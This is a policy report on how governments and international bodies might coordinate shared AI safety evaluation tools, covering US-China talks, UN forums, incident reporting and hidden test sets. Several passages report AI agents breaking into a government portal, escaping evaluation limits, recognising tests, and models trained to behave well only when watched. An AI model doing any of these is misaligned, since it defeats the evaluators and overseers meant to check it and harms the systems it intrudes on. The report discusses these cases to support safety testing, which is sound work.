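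A more specific Chinese proposal came through another channel, a July summit in Geneva hosted by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research body under China's industry ministry, launched an initiative to jointly develop ways to evaluate AI models. It asked organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarking resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. The ITU is a UN agency to which the United States also belongs, so an American company could respond there without joining anything based in Shanghai.

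WAICO's membership also creates a legal difficulty. Cuba and Iran are under American embargoes, so an American engineer might need a licence to send WAICO hidden test questions for its members to use, if the questions count as technology. Published tools would avoid this problem. Countries that want access to both sides' tools have ways to get it. Brazil has endorsed the Commons and signed the WAICO agreement, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Either could test a Chinese model with British software and share the results with both groups.

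### A forum with every country in it

The United Nations has the broad membership that all these bodies lack. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. A White House adviser represented the United States and spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the dialogue produce a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared scientific capacity. That would have been a large step towards a worldwide coordinator. The meeting was more general, and some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found it abstract, though others saw it as the first real chance for governments in the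 Global South to shape AI governance. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 members, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has a three-year remit and published its first report in July. It makes no policy recommendations, because the chairs think that would politicise its evidence. It therefore won't tell governments what to build, though it could tell them which kinds of test are missing or unreliable.

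On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue most of this. Tanner and colleagues report that participants were worried in July about the change of leadership, and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

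One of those participants saw the UN as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. If Singapore, the Chinese academy and the Commons were all planning safety tests in Malay, for example, the UN might suggest that one of them test in Swahili instead. This would save money without requiring anyone to share code. However, unlike the players in an orchestra, these bodies have not agreed to follow a conductor.

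### What each body asks of its members

France tried a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing of their systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

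The Paris Call does more to create demand for tools than to supply them. A company that has promised outside testing needs a test that outsiders can run, and shared alerts need a common format. But the promise applies only "where appropriate", which each signatory can decide for itself, so the demand may be small.

| Body or agreement | United States | China | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
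| New Delhi declaration | Yes | Yes | 88 other countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Trusted AI Commons | No | Unclear | 22 countries in all, and UNICEF |
| OECD, which runs the catalogue | Yes | No | Mostly wealthy countries |
| WAICO | No | Yes | 37 other founding members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | All other UN member states |
| Paris Call | No | No | Six countries and ten companies |

The two rivals appear together only where governments talk or sign a general statement. In September, for example, G20 ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies that covered standards. Nobody has yet offered the two a joint body with a narrow technical purpose, so this record doesn't prove that they would refuse to share anything more demanding. But a coordinator that needs both as full members from the start may wait a long time.

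### An agency on the nuclear model

Some people want a much stronger organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, which began work in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It also writes safety standards and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power. A similar AI agency could inspect large data centres, maintain common tests and train regulators to use them.

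The best argument for such an agency is that it would have its own staff, laboratories and budget, which the Commons lacks. The IAEA is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it at the height of the Cold War.

Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India think the countries that lead in AI have little interest in a global watchdog, and cite the American statement in New Delhi as evidence. Another objection is that such an agency would take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least six times while governments negotiated a similar agency for AI, and tests designed at the start would be out of date before the agency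 opened.

As with joint testing, inspectors would lack an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Counting chips would not help a bank find out whether an AI agent hides transfers.

Most of these objections apply only to the agency's inspection powers. Governments need those powers to enforce a limit on AI, but not to repair a test suite or teach a regulator to run it. A body that copied only the IAEA's technical help and safety standards would require much less of its members, and if Brookings is right about voluntary cooperation, Washington might tolerate it. It could start with a few dozen engineers and existing tools. It would not satisfy people who want an agency to prevent a dangerous race, but that is a different job from coordinating tools.

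### A laboratory run by middle powers

Another proposal is for middle powers to pay jointly for a programme that builds and runs safety tests, rather than wait for the two leading countries. Middle powers are countries with capable researchers and some money but little prospect of leading in AI, such as Canada, France, Japan or South Korea. The Brookings Institution described them as a third path of influence at the New Delhi summit, according to CPPR.

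Singh and colleagues suggest an institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that member states fund together. It would audit AI models independently and give developing countries and start-ups access to evaluation tools. They think the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, could start a discussion about it. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise also generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes.

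Middle powers could afford to fund this work together. Ten countries paying $8 million a year each would match the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. They would also worry less than the United States and China about helping a rival. American and Chinese companies could use the published tests without paying, but a middle power that mainly wants safer imported AI has no reason to object.

Access to models is a bigger obstacle. A middle-power laboratory could test any open model and any closed model on sale, but it would need the company's consent to test one before release. Even access to a released model can end abruptly, as it did when the June order against Anthropic barred all foreign nationals. Computing power is less of a problem than it seems, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing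 power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The remaining tenth would severely hamper an attempt by other countries to train a competing frontier model, but testing would be much less constrained.

Middle powers may also be cautious because they depend on the leaders. Many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. They might hesitate to fund a laboratory that publishes embarrassing results about those models. Basing the laboratory in Switzerland would not guarantee its neutrality either. CERN worked with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War, but it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

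The programme could also duplicate the Network, which most of the likely members already belong to. It would justify a separate organisation only if it did things the Network can't, such as employing its own engineers, giving every member direct access to the tests, and admitting countries like Brazil and India.

### Dues, hidden questions and trust

Intergovernmental bodies are particularly good at setting priorities because they hear from people whom institutes and companies tend to miss. The UN dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions in advance. Governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. A coordinator that asked only AI companies, or only rich countries' institutes, would probably have missed this difference. But governments often reach agreement by giving everyone something, so a steering group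 of 22 countries that meets twice a year may produce a long wish list and never decide what to build first.

Intergovernmental organisations could also be good at raising money, though none has yet done so for safety tools. A treaty can require members to pay dues. A UN member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. No open-source foundation can impose that penalty for free riding, and the Commons, as CPPR describes it, relies on voluntary contributions. In the earlier example, the developer that built the test suite left out a second language because adding it cost 3 and was worth only 1 to the developer. Three governments that each valued the language at 2 could each pay 1 and come out ahead. The secretariat in India could introduce these governments to one another, but another body would have to collect the money.

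WAICO could charge dues, and China, its host, can afford to cover most of the costs. But if China did, WAICO would have the same problem as a single large builder, whose tools reflect its own needs.

None of these organisations has much of a record in building and maintaining software. Diplomats who meet every six months can't repair a broken task promptly, so these organisations would do better to pay existing teams to do the work. They might, for example, give the maintainers of Inspect a five-year contract to support ten more languages. The OECD call reached the right people for this but offered no contracts.

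A treaty body could add the most in *deciding access*. A foundation in Delaware must obey a letter from the US government, but under a 1946 convention, no government may seize documents that the UN holds, wherever they are. So a UN office could keep the banking suite's hidden tasks and let developers in California and Hangzhou test their agents against them on the same terms. Export law would still apply to an American who sent the tasks to the office, and spies would still try to steal them. The office would therefore be a poor place to keep tests about weapons, but the risk seems acceptable for questions about bank transfers.

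An intergovernmental organisation's membership largely determines who will trust its judgement of a tool's quality. The United States is unlikely to accept a certificate from WAICO, and China would probably reject one from the OECD. Both are more likely to trust the UN's scientific panel because it doesn't tell governments what to do. The panel could review whether a widely used test measures what its makers claim, as it reviews other evidence, and leave the scoring of particular models to bodies with engineers. Chinese and British regulators might then at least accept the same test, even if each insisted on running it separately.

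## A direct arrangement between the United States and China

The United States and China have also discussed AI safety directly. Each government has power over its own companies, so the two could settle some questions about shared tools without an international body. Their talks have so far produced plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing that engineers could use.

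### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after their leaders met in San Francisco in 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where they discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). In Lima that November, the leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next entry in the Chinese broadcaster's timeline is May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and the two sides agreed to hold government talks on AI.

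Those talks began alongside a trade negotiation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and their teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

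Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. After the summit, each government published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
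| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered the US government to use the term. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese version kept "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems. It could cause trouble in a reporting rule, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A company could then argue that the rule didn't cover an ordinary agent that broke into a website.

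Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November. The commentary lists what they still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side keeps quiet. It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News he understood that it was, but in November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to set one up.

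### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The exchange on testing is the most relevant to shared tools. It would be coordination rather than collaboration in Bucknall and colleagues' terms, because Bessent offered to compare methods, not to build software or run tests together.

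He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, because their interests and approaches would not always align. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two countries could therefore exchange testing practices without requiring companies to use them.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

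American officials described more agreement than the Chinese account does. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control.

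There appears to be no public report that officials held the November session of the dialogue. They may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the session. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting lists He Lifeng among those present but doesn't mention separate talks on AI. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

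### A common format for incident reports

A standard form for reporting incidents is probably the easiest thing for the two governments to agree on. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says they could name the responsible departments, decide which incidents require notice and have officials meet technical experts regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear rules for when one side must contact the other. Both spoke to China Daily before the Washington summit (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)).

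Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese health agency's website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The Chinese agency sees an intrusion from American servers and may take it for an attack by the US government. A report could include when the intrusion happened, which system the agent entered, whether it still has access, and whom to call. Sun told Lim and Kok that early contact would help clarify facts and intentions. He thinks the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other first.

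The US government would have to reveal that an American company had lost control of an agent, and roughly what the agent could do. It could withhold the model, the training data and most of the log. It would also want to withhold the exact flaw the agent had used until somebody fixed it, since Chinese intelligence might otherwise exploit it elsewhere. By confirming the damage, the Chinese government would reveal something about the weak points in its network. The roles could easily be reversed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation this year, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

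Military incidents would be much harder to include. CCTV News, citing CNN, reports that an American military AI system mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked into the military's report on it and found that AI had helped write it. A warning about such a mistake could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also show a rival how the US military analyses intelligence. Both governments would probably leave these cases out, at least at first.

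Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" at a discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). It would begin with limited information and with incidents that are already public. For example, the two sides could fill in their form for the Medicare breach and see whether they grade its severity the same way, without revealing any secrets.

A form would shorten only part of the delay, however. If OpenAI had faced a two-day deadline to tell Washington about the Medicare breach, and Washington a one-day deadline to pass the news on, Australia would have heard almost four weeks sooner. But the company may have taken nearly eight weeks to find the breach. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned system lacks private-sector involvement. The Australian case supports him, because companies usually see an incident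 first and governments can't report it until they learn of it.

### Test protocols that each side runs at home

A shared testing protocol could help prevent such incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that technical experts discuss how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that models cannot escape. The Network's researchers had also seen agents notice that they were in a simulation, so evaluators generally face the problem of models recognising tests. China Daily reports that Sheehan expects something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

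Under a sandbox protocol, evaluators might tell an agent to stay inside the sandbox and then give it a task that would be easier to complete outside. The two countries would agree on the agent's tools, the number of runs, and what counts as an attempt to leave. Each country's evaluators would test its own models, so neither side would have to hand over a model.

Writing this down reveals little, but sharing the results would reveal more. If an agent escaped in 30 of 100 runs, disclosing that would embarrass its developer and give the rival some information about the agent's skill. The governments could begin by confirming only that a developer had completed the test before release, which is the sort of narrow claim that Shih and colleagues want to make checkable. They would also have to discuss failures carefully, because a description of an escape helps other laboratories close the same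 gap but can also help someone who wants an agent to get out. Exchanging details of flaws that have already been fixed would be safer.

Tests that models recognise pose a similar problem. If evaluators learn that a model recognises a test by the fake names in the emails, they can replace them with more realistic ones. A dishonest developer could use the same finding to train a model to behave well whenever it sees such names. Evaluators could explain the general problem to the other side and keep the clues in their current tests secret.

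James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think arms control is the right framework at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic, and a testing protocol fits that description. Such a protocol also faces few legal obstacles, since American export rules exempt most work on standards that the participants intend to publish.

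Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri wants the governments to go further. He points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he would resist a binding duty. But the governments could write the protocol first, because any later duty to test would need one.

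### A secret test set in two halves

A jointly held test set would be more ambitious, and neither government is publicly known to have proposed one. For the banking suite, a Chinese and an American team might each write 200 tasks, keep them secret so that developers can't train on them, and test models from both countries on all 400.

Such a set could expose some kinds of cheating. Suppose a Chinese model passes 90% of the Chinese tasks and 70% of the American ones. The Chinese tasks may have leaked to its developer, or they may be easier. If an American model passes 75% of each half, the halves are probably about equally hard, and a leak becomes more likely. It still isn't certain, because a model might do better on tasks about its own country's banking rules.

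The Chinese side would have to reveal more than the American side. Many leading Chinese models are open, so an American team can download one and run its secret tasks without showing them to anyone in China. The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese team would have to send its tasks to the American company's servers, where the company could record them, if the company gave it access at all. The company could instead hand over the model itself, but it would almost certainly refuse. A sealed computing environment could solve this, but engineers from both countries would have to inspect it before either side trusted it.

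Governments have one advantage over every other coordinator, because they can grant the necessary export licences and data approvals themselves. They would have good reason to approve tasks about bank transfers but not tasks about weapons, which would reveal too much however good relations between the two countries were.

### The case for starting with two

The main argument for a two-state arrangement is that it would cover most of the systems that could do serious damage. The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, and their models are close in ability. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If safety depends mostly on the least careful developer with a powerful model, an agreement between these two countries would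 cover nearly all the developers who have one.

Both governments can also make companies act, as Washington showed with its June letter to Anthropic, but this power is limited. An order restricting exports does not create a general duty to test models or report accidents, and American pre-release testing is still nominally voluntary. Chinese regulators have more formal control over public chatbots, but Sun says AI affects so many sectors that several departments may have to coordinate their communication.

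Official talks can also give Chinese researchers permission to take part. The China AI Safety and Development Association can't speak for the state, and Chan told the Brookings audience that a "green light from the top" matters in China, even if the dialogue begins modestly. An agreement between the governments could specify what the association and its American counterpart may exchange.

### Other countries and the trade truce

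Countries outside the arrangement may suffer from the accidents without hearing about them. Australia had no part in training the agent that broke into its Medicare portal, and it would have received no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Bessent's proposed threshold, a threat to national security, could also exclude a breach at a hospital in Brazil. Yuyuan Tantian argues that more countries should have a voice, although a wider forum would also give China more influence. Zhou is more favourable to starting small and thinks progress between the two countries could be a useful example for others. The example is more likely to be useful if the two countries publish their incident form and protocols for anyone to use, and promise to warn any country that an incident affects.

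Snidal's argument about relative gains also counts against a deal between only two states. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, but he still expects some cooperation on common interests.

A more immediate danger is that either government uses AI safety talks as leverage in other disputes. Bessent and He negotiate over both trade and AI, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts think these limits and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). China could respond by cancelling a session on testing, which would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up farm imports or rare earths as leverage.

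The dialogue has already survived some friction. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless, yet the two sides held their AI talks within two weeks. But both governments wanted a successful summit at the time, so the talks are weak evidence of what would happen if the truce collapsed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That offers little assurance for a project that has to continue after both leaders have left office.

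Earlier crisis lines also give reason for caution. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani thinks the two sides can easily set up the AI channel but doubts they will use it effectively. Regular contact between technical staff might help, because people who have worked through routine cases together know whom to call in an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability more lasting (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

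It would be sensible for the two governments to finish the protocol first and publish it as soon as they agree on it, which could limit the damage if talks break down. Evaluators in both countries could keep using the protocol after the talks stop. An incident channel and a secret test set depend on continued cooperation, because somebody has to answer at the other end of the channel and both teams have to keep writing new tasks for the test set.

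## Dividing the coordinator's jobs among several bodies

None of the candidates does all five jobs well. Britain's institute can maintain Inspect but can't issue a verdict that the Chinese government would trust. A UN office could keep test questions secret but has no engineers to write them. The jobs could instead be divided, with one body setting priorities, another providing the money and others writing the code. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether such arrangements work, at first with American cities in mind.

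### Many centres of decision

Critics of American city government complained in the 1950s that too many separate authorities served the same metropolitan area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that such an arrangement could be productive. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision. These centres could still work as a system if they competed, signed contracts with each other, or had somewhere to take their disputes.

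Elinor Ostrom tested this idea on police forces. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) reports that her team never found a large department that served residents better than smaller ones in the same area. Across 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. But efficiency was higher where only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio systems. Safety tools may be similar. Many groups can write test tasks in their own languages, but they probably need only one or two frameworks to run them.

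Ostrom then applied the idea to climate change. She wanted a global treaty but argued that doing nothing until governments agreed on one "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". Cities and companies could start at once because saving energy also cuts their own bills. By 2010 the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had promised to reduce emissions, although Ostrom conceded that such efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions. Safety tools also have local benefits. Kenya, for example, gains from a fraud test in Kiswahili even if no other country helps to build it.

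The comparison with cities is weaker for disputes, because American cities share courts and a national government, while the United States and China have no authority above them that could settle a disagreement over a test suite. Ostrom also found that people cooperate more when they can build trust and see that others are doing their part. This is fairly easy for the engineers who maintain a shared program, but not for their governments.

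*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that polycentric governance, with its overlapping centres of authority, makes a system more resilient, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that it makes a system harder for one interest to capture. Both arguments are theoretical. Giving several bodies the power to block decisions makes capture harder, but it can also slow decisions down.

### Working through willing partners

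Independent bodies still need somebody to bring them together. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) explains how an organisation with little power can do this. Duncan Snidal, one of its four authors, argued that relative gains matter less when there are many states.

An organisation can work through others by delegation or orchestration. In delegation, it gives an agent authority under a contract, pays it, checks its work and can take the authority back. In orchestration, the organisation has no such control. It looks for a partner that already shares its goal and supports that partner with money, guidance or a public endorsement. The partner takes part voluntarily and can leave.

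As the internet spread, the World Health Organization worked with new networks that shared information about disease outbreaks, even though some governments wanted to remain the only source of reports about outbreaks in their countries. By the time governments noticed, the networks had proved useful against SARS, and the governments approved them. The small secretariat of the Trusted AI Commons could use the same approach. It can't order Singapore's engineers to add a language to Moonshot, but it can ask them, find a funder and endorse the result.

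According to Abbott and colleagues, an agent under contract may be unwilling to do work it is capable of, while a voluntary partner may want to do the work but lack the ability. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation, but people on every side despised those groups for refusing to take sides. Similarly, the researchers keenest to work with both Washington and Beijing may have little influence in either.

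Orchestration also tends to fail when the partner risks a serious loss. A university risks little by translating public test tasks, but an American university that lends hidden tasks to a Chinese company on the Entity List could face legal penalties, and a UN endorsement would not protect it. Voluntary partners are therefore best suited to open tools, while work that carries legal risk needs a government's permission.

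### Researchers who set the agenda

Setting priorities carries little legal risk, and researchers from rival countries have already done some of it together. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical research on AI safety. They published the result as *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). A planning committee wrote the first draft, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

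The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several members of the Network also sent people, but nobody from the American institute is on the list. All the contributors spoke for themselves, which probably made agreement easier but also means that no government or company promised to act on what they agreed.

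The contributors identified "areas of mutual interest", where competitors have their own reasons to share what they learn, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. They gave four main examples:

- risk thresholds, meaning the level of danger at which a developer has to act
- some tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance when a country discovers that a new system could help criminals everywhere
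- records of serious AI incidents, and the systems for collecting them
- assessments of how well developers' risk management works.

They made an exception for methods of drawing out more dangerous capabilities, which may be too sensitive to share. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, so it is not independent support for their ratings. It does show that people from competing companies and countries were willing to put their names to the same list. But the list covers dozens of research problems without ranking them, so a funder with only enough money for one test suite would still have to choose which one to fund.

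A group with more Chinese members published another list in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, and staff of Chinese institutions wrote the text. The contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the European group SaferAI, but no American AI developer. The report leaves out military uses of AI and does not represent the position of any country.

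The writers first assessed how well 24 countries were prepared, using public information. Only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. They then proposed joint work in five areas:

- **Testing.** Countries would agree on protocols, build benchmarks together and jointly attack models under controlled conditions. They would start by comparing methods and might later recognise one another's results.
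- **Verification.** Evaluators would review developers' commitments, check how models behave, and explore hardware checks and audits that protect private data.
- **Incidents.** Governments would use the same basic fields in their reports, name contact points, set deadlines for responding and hold joint exercises.
- **Agents and open models.** Developers would follow minimum rules on what agents may do, when a human must confirm an action and how to stop or reverse it. They would release open models in stages, depending on the risk of misuse.
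- **Capacity building.** Countries with more resources would share cheap tools and materials in local languages, and local teams would help to develop and maintain them.

The World Internet Conference also wants to divide responsibilities according to what each party controls. For example, companies would keep records and make evaluation possible, while research bodies would test independently. This is close to a polycentric arrangement, but it has no budget and doesn't specify which institution would do what. A year earlier, the same programme's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) called for a system centred on the United Nations. In the new report, the UN mainly promotes dialogue and capacity building. This suggests that some Chinese experts could accept an arrangement without a single centre, though it doesn't establish a change in Chinese policy.

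The lists from Singapore and Beijing both cover risk tests, verification and incident reporting. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to both, so the overlap is less impressive than it looks. A funder could still sensibly start with these shared topics, since neither side would have to adopt the other's agenda.

### Features that reduce the need for trust

Several technical features can make it easier for rivals to use a tool that the other side helped build. For example, an open licence lets users fork a project if its owner shuts them out, although they may lose its maintainers, as with Linux.

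Mirrored copies protect against the loss of one host. If a test suite is on servers in Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil, an outage or a government order in one country leaves two copies online. Mirrors preserve only what already exists, so they would not keep a live service such as the CVE catalogue up to date. If somebody alters one of the copies, users can detect it with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash.

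Reproducible builds extend this check to finished programs. Engineers can read a program's source code, but most users download a packaged version, which is much harder to inspect. A dishonest maintainer could publish clean code and hide something in the package. In a reproducible build, the same code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. An engineer in Beijing and another in Washington can each build the program and compare its hash with that of the official download. If the hashes match, the package contains what the public code produces. But there might still be a backdoor in the code or in a tool that both engineers used, and a program that no one has tampered with can still run a bad test.

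Test questions are different because publishing them can spoil them. Countries could publish the test method and some sample tasks, while each keeps its own hidden set. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, similarly splits its tasks into public and private sets, and outsiders can audit the private set without seeing it. Both sets contain a canary, a distinctive marker that can help reveal whether a developer trained a model on them. These measures protect against leaked questions, but not against every way of gaming the test.

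*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that whoever holds a private test has sole control over access, updates and scoring. National test sets divide this control among countries but don't prevent each country from writing questions that suit its own models. The sets may differ in difficulty, so a small common set that every country runs would help evaluators compare results. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that hidden questions can leak when evaluators run them through a developer's online service.

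*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for using several safeguards at once, because each prevents a problem the others don't. The organisers would keep the tasks sealed so that developers could not train on them, and run every model with the same software so that developers could not choose the settings that most favoured their models. Developers would also have to submit a fixed version in advance, which would stop them from reporting only their best results.

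The organisers would release the tasks after the event. A country could adapt this by publishing the hash of its hidden set of questions, using the set for a year and then releasing it. Outsiders could then check that nobody had changed the questions, but they would have to wait a year to judge whether the questions were any good.

Published results help outsiders look for mistakes and cheating, especially if they include the model's answer to every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such records would let researchers look for signs that questions had leaked. For example, a model might do much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating. Outsiders still can't see results that an evaluator decides not to publish.

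### A test suite for agents in twelve languages

Suppose several countries want a permanent suite that tests AI agents for fraud and data leaks in twelve languages. The Network's agent test was a small version of this. Seah and colleagues took most of its tasks from seven public datasets. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* says the test aims to "seed a common approach" to multilingual safety testing. A permanent suite would need China's participation and steadier funding.

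A panel of researchers, chosen much as they were for the Singapore conference, could set priorities by ranking the risks and languages and publishing its reasons. It should include people from countries such as Kenya and India, because a panel of leading laboratories might choose only the languages of their existing markets. If the US government told American researchers not to take part, the panel could still publish a ranking, but it would lose expertise, and American companies might give the ranking less weight.

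*Raising money.* Five middle powers could each pay a fifth of the cost. If the suite cost $4 million a year (an illustrative figure), each would pay $800,000. They could first build a reserve equal to one year's budget. If one country stopped paying, the reserve would cover its share for five years, long enough to find a replacement. The United States and China could contribute, but the suite would not depend on either.

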